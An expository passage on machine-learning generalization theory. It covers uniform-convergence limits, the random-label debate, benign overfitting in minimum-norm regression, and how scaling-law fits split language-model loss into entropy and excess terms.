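In 2023 Gastpar, Nachum, Shafer and Weinberger proved that no bound computed from only the training set and the learned predictor can be uniformly tight in overparameterized settings, where the class is too rich for the data to determine the right predictor. A uniformly tight bound is close to the population risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. The result covers bounds based on norms and margins, so it limits what better complexity measures could achieve.

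The shattered set from the no-free-lunch theorem shows why. Suppose it has ten million equally likely images, the true labelling is random, and there are 50,000 training examples. If the algorithm happens to return exactly the true labelling, its error is zero. If it instead copies the training labels and flips a coin for every other image, its error is about 49.75%.

The two worlds can't be told apart from the training set and the learned predictor alone, because in both worlds the predictor looks like a random labelling that agrees with the training examples. Any formula based only on them will therefore give similar values in both worlds. If it is valid in the second world, it must usually give nearly 50% in the first, even though the predictor there is perfect.

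Knowing the learning algorithm would help tighten the bound, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that bounds using this knowledge also involve a trade-off. If an algorithm performs well on certain overparameterized distributions, no bound can be uniformly tight for it.

This doesn't rule out a tight bound for real networks on real photographs, because the bound doesn't also have to be tight for random labellings. A PAC-Bayes prior is in effect a guess about which predictors will fit the data. The bound can be tight when the guess is right but is loose otherwise.

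### Did the random-label result kill deep learning theory?

In 2026 LawrenceC, a user of the online forum LessWrong, revived the debate with a post titled *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. The paper is the one by Zhang and colleagues, and by "deep learning theory" LawrenceC means the attempt to use generalization bounds to explain why networks trained with SGD succeed. LawrenceC admits that the title exaggerates a bit. According to the post, researchers in early 2016 were cautiously optimistic that they would find a sense in which trained networks are simple, but the experiments by Zhang and colleagues then showed that this simplicity couldn't be a property of the hypothesis class, or of the algorithm considered apart from the data.

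LawrenceC told a reader that if the older theories had been right, networks would have failed to fit random labels or would have needed far more training steps to do so, perhaps 100 times as many. They actually needed between 1.5 and 3.5 times as many.

Another commenter objected that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's 2014 textbook already contained two ways around the result, PAC-Bayes and nonuniform learning. Nonuniform learning divides a huge class into a list of smaller ones and gives each its own bound, with a larger penalty for those further down the list. Both methods can give a simple predictor a small bound even if the whole class can fit anything. The commenter suggested that a theorist in 2016 could have concluded that SGD has an implicit bias toward simple predictors, and that the only remaining task was to find the right measure of simplicity.

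The commenter's logic is right. The following year, Dziugaite and Roy used one of these tools to get a bound that was informative for true labels and vacuous for random ones. But most of the difficulty has been finding the right measure. Norm-based measures grew when they should have shrunk, and the PAC-Bayes bound on MNIST allowed a gap more than 20 times the measured one.

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem shows that two-sided uniform convergence can fail completely for a network that predicts well. It doesn't show that this happens on MNIST or in language models, and it leaves room for bounds on altered networks. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that randomizing or compressing a network may work precisely because it removes the small-scale irregularities that make uniform convergence fail. LawrenceC's second post, a day after the first, treated the paper as the final blow to this line of work,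 which overstates what the theorem shows.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on both sets of language-model bounds described above, argues in another paper that deep learning is not so mysterious or different from other methods. He says that a class that can fit anything will not necessarily overfit if learning has a soft preference for simple predictors, and that PAC-Bayes and description-length theory already describe this. He adds that other flexible models behave the same way. One example is the kernel method that fitted MNIST exactly and still had a test error of 1.2%. Lotfi and colleagues similarly write that neural networks can fit random labels but "encode a preference for the correct ones".

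Wilson's argument removes the apparent paradox in the random-label experiment. True labels, unlike random ones, have a pattern that a short description can capture, so a bound based on description length should differ between the two. The argument doesn't explain why SGD ends up at predictors with short descriptions, because these bounds measure how compressible the network is after training. Dziugaite and Roy also left this question open. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) found no satisfactory explanation among the many attempts since 2016.

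Some participants in the 2026 discussion thought that singular learning theory had already provided one. In that theory, simple predictors correspond to larger regions of weight space, which makes them more probable under a Bayesian posterior. Others replied that the theory is about Bayesian learning, not SGD, and that it shows that networks strongly favour some solutions without showing that those are the good ones. LawrenceC later became somewhat more optimistic about other kinds of theory, especially the study of extremely wide networks, but still considered the 2016 and 2019 results damning for the older bounds.

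## What does the gap tell us when a model fits its training data perfectly?

It tells us the population risk and nothing else. If the training error is zero, then

$$\text{gap}(\hat f) = R(\hat f) - 0 = R(\hat f) \;\ge\; R^*.$$

An interpolating model's gap therefore can't fall below the Bayes risk, however many examples it trained on. When the labels are noisy, even a nearly optimal model of this kind has a large gap, and only the excess risk shows how close it is to the best predictor.

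### An example with noisy labels

Suppose the text of a message fully determines whether it is spam, but a labeller reverses 10% of the labels at random, in both old and new mail. A filter that was always correct would disagree with 10% of the labels, so the Bayes risk is 10%. The engineer trains a filter that fits all 10,000 training labels, including about 1,000 wrong ones, and it disagrees with 12% of new labels. Its gap is 12 points and its excess risk is 2 points. The table compares it with two other filters.

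| Filter | Training error | Population risk | Gap | Excess risk over Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolates and predicts well | 0% | 12% | 12 points | 2 points |
| Predicts equally well without interpolating | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Memorizes the training set and guesses elsewhere | 0% | 50% | 50 points | 40 points |

The first two filters are equally accurate on new mail, but the first has a gap six times as large because it fitted the wrong labels.

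The 12% also makes the first filter look worse than it is. If a filter disagrees with the *correct* label on a share $d$ of new messages, its error on the noisy labels is $0.9d + 0.1(1-d) = 0.1 + 0.8d$. Setting this equal to 12% gives $d = 2.5\%$, so the filter classifies 97.5% of new messages correctly.

The difficulty disappears without label noise, because the gap, the excess risk and the population risk of an interpolating model are then all equal, as Nokleby and Beirami (2021) note in *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*.

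### How accurate would a useful bound have to be?

For an interpolating model, a bound on the gap is also a bound on the population risk, because its training error is zero. In the spam example, a valid bound must be at least 10%, the error rate of the best predictor, and an informative one must be below 50%, the error rate of guessing. To show that the filter's excess risk is at most 5 points, the bound would have to be 15% or less. The true gap is 12%, so such a bound could exceed it by at most a quarter.

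In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) argued that any useful bound on the gap would need tight constants for this reason, and said they knew of no such bounds. In the survey *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) calculates how tight the bound must be. If a share $q$ of the labels in a noiseless two-class problem is replaced with coin flips, the Bayes risk is $q/2$ and the risk of guessing is $1/2$, so an informative bound can be at most $1/q$ times the Bayes risk. With 80% of the labels randomized, the bound must lie between 40% and 50%, a factor of 1.25.

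Typical bounds contain logarithms and constants far larger than that. They also rely on a measure of capacity, such as a norm, which would have to follow the noise level closely. Belkin finds it hard to see how it could, unless the measure involved something like cross-validation.

The argument is strongest when there is a lot of noise. If only 2% of the labels are random, the allowed factor is 50, and an ordinary bound might manage that. Belkin and colleagues therefore needed evidence that interpolating models still predict well when the noise is heavy. They used kernel machines, which predict with a weighted sum over the training examples,

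$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K(x_i, x),$$

where the kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. For common kernels, exactly one function of this form interpolates the data. It is also the interpolating function with the smallest norm in the space of functions that belongs to the kernel.

In one artificial problem with 50-dimensional inputs, two overlapping classes gave a Bayes risk of about 15.9%. The interpolating classifier stayed within 5% of the best possible accuracy, even with extra label noise. In another problem, where the classes were almost perfectly separable, adding 1% label noise increased the norm of the solution more than tenfold, but the error stayed close to the Bayes risk.

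They also added noise to the ten-class MNIST digits. With 80% of the labels randomized, the Bayes risk is at least 72% and guessing has a risk of 90%. The interpolating classifiers still did clearly better than guessing. According to Belkin, the risk of the commonly used Laplace kernel followed the Bayes risk very closely even at this noise level.

Belkin and colleagues also proved that, with noisy labels and a Gaussian kernel, any function that fits the training labels with some margin has a norm of at least

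$$A\,e^{B n^{1/d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $A$ and $B$ are constants. Most bounds for kernel methods grow like a power of the norm, so they eventually diverge. The theorem has little force in high dimensions at realistic sample sizes, though. With $d = 50$, $n^{1/d}$ rises only from 1.20 to 1.32 as $n$ goes from 10,000 to a million. The better evidence is that the norms in the experiments did grow quickly with the amount of data, while the test error didn't.

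### How can a model fit noise without predicting badly?

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is the oldest interpolating method with a guarantee. With plenty of data, its risk is at most twice the Bayes risk. In the spam example, the neighbour's label and the new label are each wrong 10% of the time, so they disagree on $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of messages, giving an excess risk of 8 percentage points.

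Another method, simplicial interpolation, does better in high dimensions. It divides the space into simplexes (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training points at the corners, and interpolates linearly inside each one. In Belkin's example, the correct label is the same everywhere, but one corner of a simplex has the wrong label. The prediction is wrong only in a smaller copy of the simplex around that corner. This copy has half the side length, so in $d$ dimensions it has $1/2^d$ of the volume. That is a quarter of the area in two dimensions but less than 0.1% of the volume in ten, so in high dimensions the model can fit the wrong label with almost no effect on its predictions for new points.

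The guarantees for these methods compare the model's risk directly with the Bayes risk, without using the gap. For simplicial interpolation, the excess risk shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension grows. Some learning theorists returned to excess risk because the gap could no longer show whether fitting the noise had done harm. Their results assume a good deal about the distribution, which avoids the obstacles to certifying excess risk from data alone.

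### Minimum-norm linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, analysed what may be the simplest case. The labels are $y = x^\top\theta^* + \text{noise}$, and there are more coefficients than examples, so many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. The algorithm returns the shortest of them,

$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y,$$

where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs. Gradient descent converges to the same solution if it starts from zero, which is one reason to study it. "Benign overfitting" means that the excess risk of $\hat\theta$ is close to zero even though it has fitted all the noise.

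Whether this happens depends on how the inputs vary. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after removing the $k$ strongest:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

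(The symbol $R_k$ is theirs and has nothing to do with risk.) If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of directions. If a few dominate, both are lower. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. If $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess risk is at most

$$c\,\|\theta^*\|^2\lambda_1 \max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{r_0}{n}},\ \frac{r_0}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right\} + c\,\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

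where $\sigma^2$ measures the size of the noise and $c$ is a constant. The first part comes from distorting the true coefficients and the second from fitting the noise. They also prove a lower bound proportional to $k^*/n + n/R_{k^*}$, so the second part has the right form.

An example based on the "junk features" model of Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, shows why the noise does so little harm. It has 10,000 training examples, 20 strong directions with variance 1 each, and 10 million weak directions that have a total variance of 100 and don't affect the label. The noise has variance 1, and $\theta^*$ has length 1.

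The model fits the noise using the weak directions. For a training example, ten million tiny contributions all push the prediction towards the noisy label, and together they reproduce its noise almost exactly. For a new example, the contributions have random signs and nearly cancel, leaving a variance of about $n/R_{k^*} = 10{,}000/10{,}000{,}000 = 0.001$.

Estimating the 20 strong coefficients adds about $k^*/n = 0.002$. The fit also shrinks these coefficients by about 1%, which adds 0.0001. The excess risk is about 0.003, and the gap is about 1.003. The gap is therefore more than 300 times the excess risk, whereas it was at most twice the excess risk in the earlier least-squares examples.

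Both the number of weak directions and their total variance matter. If there are too few weak directions, a predictor can't fit the noise without hurting its predictions on new data. For Gaussian inputs, Zhou and colleagues give the lowest expected excess risk that any interpolating predictor could achieve, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. With $p$ directions in total, this minimum is $\sigma^2 n/(p-1-n)$. For $n = 10{,}000$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2 = 1$, it is 0.001 with 10 million directions, 0.11 with 100,000, and 1.0 with 20,000.

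If instead the weak directions have too much total variance, the fit uses them to reproduce both the noise and the signal. If their total variance were a million rather than 100, the fit would shrink the strong coefficients by 99% and predict hardly better than a constant.

These requirements conflict, because slowly decaying variances tend to have a large sum. Bartlett and colleagues show that, for a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions whose variances decay like $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. A much wider range of decay patterns allows benign overfitting when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples.

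An engineer couldn't use the theorem to certify a model, because its constants are unspecified and it depends on variances that are hard to estimate. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that when overfitting is benign, the sample gives very poor estimates of the true variances.

### Uniform convergence over interpolating predictors

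Zhou and colleagues asked whether uniform convergence could have predicted this success. The ordinary version could not, because in their model the worst gap among predictors whose norm is no larger than that of $\hat\theta$ grows without limit as the data accumulate.

Restricting the class to predictors that the algorithm would typically return doesn't help either, because Nagarajan and Kolter's flipped-noise argument applies. If a predictor is trained with the signs of all the weak features reversed, its error on each original training point is twice the noise at that point. Its mean squared error on the original data is therefore $4\sigma^2$, while its population risk is close to $\sigma^2$. A two-sided bound would have to allow a gap of at least $3\sigma^2$.

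But this troublesome predictor doesn't interpolate the original data. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked only at predictors that do, and that also have limited length:

$$\sup_{\|\theta\|\le B,\ \hat R(\theta)=0} \big[R(\theta) - \hat R(\theta)\big].$$

This class depends on the training set, which the ordinary definition of uniform convergence doesn't allow, though textbooks use the same restriction for problems without noise. As the number of weak features and then the sample size go to infinity, the largest gap among interpolating predictors up to $\alpha$ times as long as $\hat\theta$ approaches $\alpha^2\sigma^2$, which equals the Bayes risk when $\alpha = 1$. Practical algorithms rarely find the exact minimum, but a predictor 10% longer than necessary still has a risk of at most $1.21\sigma^2$ in the limit.

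So a bound as tight as the one Belkin and colleagues had called for exists, at least in this model. The constants were the obstacle, since an earlier general theorem gave a bound of the same form but with a leading factor of $200{,}000\log^3 n$, or about 156 million for 10,000 examples.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. Every interpolating predictor of length at most $B$ (where $B$ is at least the length of $\theta^*$) has a population risk of at most

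$$(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}{n},$$

with high probability, where $\gamma$ shrinks as the sample grows. They then bound the length of $\hat\theta$ and recover the consistency result of Bartlett and colleagues, under slightly more general conditions.

In the junk-features example, the squared length of $\hat\theta$ is about 101 and the average squared length of an input is 120. Without $\gamma$, the formula gives $101 \times 120/10{,}000 = 1.21$, while the true population risk is 1.003. An engineer could compute 1.21 from data, but would need to know that the noise variance is 1 to deduce that the excess risk is at most 0.21.

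The correction $\gamma$ isn't negligible in practice. Koehler and colleagues have a sharper version that counts only the variance of the weak directions, but its $\gamma$ includes a constant of up to 66. At that value and 95% confidence, the theorem would apply here only with at least about 180,000 training examples. It is more useful for explaining why short interpolating predictors do well than for certifying that a particular one does.

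### Bounds that use only the learned predictor

Bartlett and Long prove that certain upper bounds on excess risk can be far too loose for minimum-norm regression. These bounds depend only on the learned predictor, the sample size and the confidence level, hold for a broad set of distributions, and do not get much worse with slightly more data. For any such bound, there are quite ordinary distributions on which the excess risk shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2 for most sample sizes.

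The proof resembles the urn argument of Müller and colleagues. Suppose the input takes one of 10,000 equally likely values and the training set has 10,000 draws. About 37% of the values appear exactly once. At each of these, the predictor copies one noisy label, so its expected squared error on a new label is $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. The excess risk is therefore at least $0.37\sigma^2$.

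If we merge repeated inputs and average their labels, minimum-norm regression returns the same predictor as before. But the merged data look like a smaller sample from a continuous distribution on which overfitting is benign. A bound that depends only on the predictor and the sample size can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to be large in both.

Belkin cites this as proof that no good bounds can exist for a broad range of models, which is too strong. Koehler and colleagues reply that the result covers only bounds that ignore the training error, whereas their own bound requires that error to be zero. This matters in the example because a predictor can't fit two different labels at the same input, so with 10,000 draws from 10,000 values, the training error would be about $0.37\sigma^2$ rather than zero. They also reply that Bartlett and Long rule out bounds on the excess risk, whereas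 the theorem of Koehler and colleagues bounds the gap.

### From linear models to neural networks

Some of these results don't even carry over to other kinds of linear regression. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) replaces the Euclidean length with other norms and drops the assumption of Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues found benign overfitting for the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute coefficients) with Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir show that if each input coordinate is instead a fixed number with a random sign, the excess risk can grow like $\sigma^2\log n$. For $\ell_p$ norms with $p > 1$, overfitting can be benign without Gaussian inputs, but the conditions depend on the norm.

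This matters for neural networks because the optimizer influences which norm is small. In various settings, Adam selects the solution with the smallest $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the size of the largest coefficient. Ten million equally small coefficients have the same $\ell_\infty$ norm as one of them, so a solution can reproduce the signal with many weak directions and still have a small norm. For $\ell_\infty$, Barzilai and Shamir require the variance of each weak direction times the *square* of their number to be much less than $n$. In the junk-features example, this product is a billion and $n$ is 10,000, so the condition fails. The corresponding condition for Euclidean length holds, since the total variance of 100 is well below 10,000. The same data could therefore be safe to overfit with plain gradient descent but unsafe with Adam.

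The neural tangent kernel, which describes extremely wide networks, is the usual way to connect linear regression to deep learning. The weights of these networks change so little during training that the network is nearly a linear function of them. Bartlett and colleagues note that this setting has the slowly decaying variances and the large but finite dimension that benign overfitting needs. But their theorem doesn't apply here, because its proof assumes that the inputs are built from independent components, and these aren't. They also call the setting "somewhat unrealistic". Ordinary networks change their features substantially during training, which a fixed kernel doesn't capture.

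Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, let the kernel change during training. They divide the possible errors on the training set into a "signal channel", where training reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", where it didn't. They prove that error in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. For squared loss, they also prove that a linear formula gives the change in test outputs from the change in training outputs. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual change in test outputs and a relative error of 0.165. The formula depends on the whole course of training, so it can only be applied to a finished run.

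Litman and Guo explain benign overfitting as noise that sits in the reservoir, which contains the errors that training left alone. This is puzzling for a network that fits noisy labels exactly, because it has zero training error, so no such errors remain.

Their analysis of noise *inside* the signal channel seems more relevant. They show that when the network trains on small batches, random noise moves the test predictions more slowly than real signal does. Part of the noise averages out between batches, and the rest is about $1/\sqrt n$ as strong as the signal, or 1% for 10,000 examples. The result requires training to be stable when individual examples change. They also use the theory to derive a training method meant to fit less noise. It updates a weight only if the gradient is consistent enough across the examples in a batch.

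*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also covers networks that learn features. It gives guarantees for fully connected networks of finite width. These guarantees depend on the particular trained network and hold under conditions on its learned features that a user can check. If such a network interpolates noisy labels, any guarantee on its gap still has to lie between the Bayes risk and the risk of guessing.

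Interpolation isn't always the best choice, even where it is harmless. If only a few features matter and the number of features is proportional to the number of examples, the lasso (least squares with an $\ell_1$ penalty) can approach the Bayes risk, but Zhou and colleagues point out that no interpolating method can. Belkin notes that people who train neural networks typically stop before the model fits the training data perfectly. The training error is then above zero, so the gap no longer equals the population risk.

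## Which quantity do developers of large language models track?

Developers of large language models mostly track the loss on text the model hasn't trained on, which estimates population risk. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and it usually sees most of that text only once. Such a model is far from interpolating its training data, with a training loss well above zero and almost the same as its loss on new text, so developers have little reason to report the gap. They use excess risk, usually under other names, when they forecast what loss a larger model or more text would achieve.

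### Why one pass leaves almost no gap

Suppose the engineer trains the spam filter on a stream of messages. The filter guesses a label for each message, the engineer records the loss, and only then does the filter adjust its weights. The weights $w_t$ after $t$ messages don't depend on message $z_{t+1}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(w_t, z_{t+1}) \mid w_t] = R(w_t).$$

The recorded loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the current filter's population risk, just as if the message had come from a test set. The same is true of a batch of text that a language model hasn't yet trained on. The training curve that developers watch is made of these losses, so during a single pass it is also a test curve. (Its average over the whole run is too high for the final model, because it includes losses from early, worse weights.)

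The training error, as defined earlier, is the loss of the final weights on all the old data, so this recorded loss is a different quantity. Seeing each example once doesn't guarantee that the final model's gap is small. Recursive least squares, for instance, uses each data point once, in sequence, and still ends up with exactly the ordinary least-squares fit. In the earlier example with 100 points and 20 coefficients, the loss on the hundredth point just before the fit uses it is an unbiased estimate of the test error at that stage, and its expected value is 1.26. The final fit still has an expected training error of 0.80 and a gap of 0.45.

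The train-test gap stays small for language models because no single piece of text has much influence. Each token is one of perhaps a trillion and contributes to one small training step. Passages that appear on thousands of web pages are an exception, since the model in effect trains on them many times.

### The same network with and without fresh data

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, used single-pass training to study networks that do reuse their data. They compare a network $f_t$ after $t$ training steps on a limited data set with a network $f_t^{\text{iid}}$ that takes the same number of steps but gets fresh examples every time:

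$$R(f_t) = R(f_t^{\text{iid}}) + \underbrace{\big[R(f_t) - R(f_t^{\text{iid}})\big]}_{\text{bootstrap error}}.$$

Both terms on the right involve only performance on new data. The bootstrap error is the extra error on new data that comes from reusing examples, so it is different from both the train-test gap and the excess risk over the best predictor.

To measure the effect of reusing data, they needed far more images than CIFAR-10 has, so they generated 6 million similar ones with an image model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. One copy of each network made 100 passes over 50,000 images, and the other made one pass over 5 million. They stopped both copies early if the first one's training error reached 1%. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the two copies' test errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other. Networks that nearly interpolate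 their training data have large train-test gaps, so here reusing data increased test error only slightly even when the gap was large.

These figures are for "soft error", which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The choice of measure matters when labels are noisy. In the spam problem with 10% of labels reversed, a network with unlimited fresh data would learn to give the more likely label a probability of 90%. Its ordinary error would be 10%, but its soft error would be $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$. A network that interpolates may behave as if it drew a label at random with the right probabilities, which gives 18% on both measures. The two networks would then have the same soft error, even though their ordinary errors differ by 8 points.

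The experiments cover only image classification, and the comparison has to end at some point in training, because the network with fresh data would keep improving after the other had levelled off. Still, Nakkiran and colleagues had described the situation of language models quite well by 2020. They expected every model trained on a billion or more examples to have a small train-test gap, so the only remaining question would be how low a loss it reaches and how quickly.

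### Scaling laws split the loss into excess terms

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tried to answer that question with a formula. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the final losses with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $L$ is the log loss in nats per token. They used the smoothed training loss for $L$, on the grounds that it estimates the test loss without bias when the model never runs out of new text.

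The terms correspond to the split of the risk into Bayes risk, approximation error and estimation error:

- $E$ is the Bayes risk, here the entropy of the text.
- $A/N^\alpha$ is the approximation error, the extra loss that the best network with $N$ weights would have even with unlimited text.
- $B/D^\beta$ covers estimation and optimization error together. In a single pass, $D$ also fixes the number of training steps, so the formula can't distinguish too little text from too little training.

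$L - E$ is the excess risk over the Bayes predictor, and $B/D^\beta$ alone is the excess risk over the best predictor in the class. The train-test gap doesn't appear in the formula. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that fill in masked text, and labels $B/D^\beta$ "training error", although it isn't the loss on the training data.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, which give

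$$\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} \approx 0.083, \qquad \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 0.163.$$

The predicted loss is 1.94 nats, of which about 0.25 is excess. Two-thirds of the excess comes from the limited amount of text.

### The excess depends on a number nobody has observed

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from the original plots and refitted the formula. The published constants fit the recovered data poorly and disagreed with the results of two other methods in the original paper. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would require over 600,000 training runs, and there were probably fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the bad fit to an optimizer that stopped too early, and found that rounding the constants had biased the predictions further. Rounding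 matters because the exponents apply to large numbers. With $\beta = 0.285$ instead of 0.28, the data term above would be 0.142 instead of 0.163.

Their own constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) made another fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, using results for C4, a different collection of web text. The table applies all three fits to a model of Chinchilla's size.

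| Fit | $E$ | Model-size term | Data term | Excess over $E$ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues (C4) | 1.87 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 0.16 | 2.02 |

The refit changes the predicted loss by only 2% but cuts the excess, $L - E$, by more than a third. $L$ can be measured in a training run, but $E$ has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve as $N$ and $D$ go to infinity. Two curves can nearly agree over the range of the experiments and still approach different limits.

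A training run with 100 times as many weights and 100 times as much text could distinguish the original constants from the new ones, because the original constants predict a loss of 1.75 and the new ones predict 1.85. A loss of 1.75 on the same kind of text would show that 1.82 was too high for the entropy. A higher loss would be less conclusive, because a trained model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy.

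There are also doubts about the formula itself, which matter because the quantity lies at infinity and has to be extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the compute used for the fit. On one full set of runs, a rival formula in *Skaling* (2026) has about a third of the error when extrapolating to larger models, but it hardly improves the most distant extrapolations. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and concludes that choices about the form of the law, the training and the fitting can significantly change the findings.

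Even a perfect fit might not give the true entropy. Finzi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what is random in principle from what only looks random to an observer with limited computing power. For example, someone who knows a pseudorandom number generator's program and starting value can predict every digit of its output, but no practical model could learn to do so from the digits alone. If training text contains material like this, $E$ includes loss that a predictor with unlimited computing power could avoid. The excess in a scaling law is then measured from the limit of one family of models, and a better design might get below that limit.

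Developers can plan a training run without settling any of this. Training takes roughly $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so for a fixed $C$ they choose $N$ to minimize

$$E + AN^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{C}{6N}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

The derivative with respect to $N$ doesn't contain $E$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a best ratio of tokens to weights proportional to $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, this ratio hardly changes with the compute budget $C$, and the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight.

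The other constants affect the optimal model size. For a budget of $5.76\times10^{23}$ operations, the original fit gives 40 billion weights. The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give about 72 billion and those of Muennighoff and colleagues 70 billion, both close to Chinchilla's actual size. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the rule optimizes only the loss at a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run.

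### When the text runs out

On a second pass through the training text, the weights already depend on that text, so the recorded loss tends to underestimate the loss on new text. Developers then need a separate held-out set to estimate the loss on new text.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much repeated text is worth. Up to four passes, the loss on held-out text was nearly as low as with the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less. Their formula replaces $D$ with an effective number of tokens,

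$$D' = U\big[1 + r\,(1 - e^{-k/r})\big],$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $k$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $r$ is about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes over new text, 40 passes are worth about 15, and no number of passes is worth much more than 16. This is again a model of held-out loss, and it describes how repetition reduces the data term of the excess. It can't describe overfitting, because $D'$ never falls as $k$ grows.

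Overfitting does happen. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited themselves to 200 million tokens but put no limit on computation. With standard settings, adding passes over the data or weights to the model eventually raised the held-out loss. Penalizing large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual prevented this, and the loss then fell steadily as the models grew. They judged each method by the loss its curve approached as model size went to infinity, which in Hoffmann's terms is $E$ plus the data term. By this measure, their best method, which also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, needed about a fifth as much data as their baseline.

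The gap would have been a poor guide in these experiments. A stronger penalty normally raises the training loss, so part of any reduction in the gap comes from fitting the training text less well. The held-out loss shows whether the penalty improved predictions on new text. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) also compared methods by held-out loss in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, and found that models trained to fill in masked text make better use of repeated data than models that predict the next token. A likely reason is that each pass hides different words, which gives the model a different prediction task each time.

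### The loss curves of 2026

Leading companies had rarely published their pretraining losses before OpenAI's chief scientist did so on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post reports the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity is the average log loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The post proposes this measure as a basis for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards.

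These are held-out losses, not train-test gaps, but they carry some information about excess risk. Although the entropy of the code is unknown, it cancels when we subtract one model's loss from another's, so the difference in loss equals the difference in excess risk. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 and GPT-4.5 about 0.876, so GPT-4.5's excess risk is lower by about 0.028. We can't tell what share of GPT-4o's excess risk that is. It would be 27% if the entropy were 0.8 and 7% if it were 0.5.

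The cancellation requires every loss to be in the same units. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, which divides text into tokens differently. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model will have an 11% higher loss per token.

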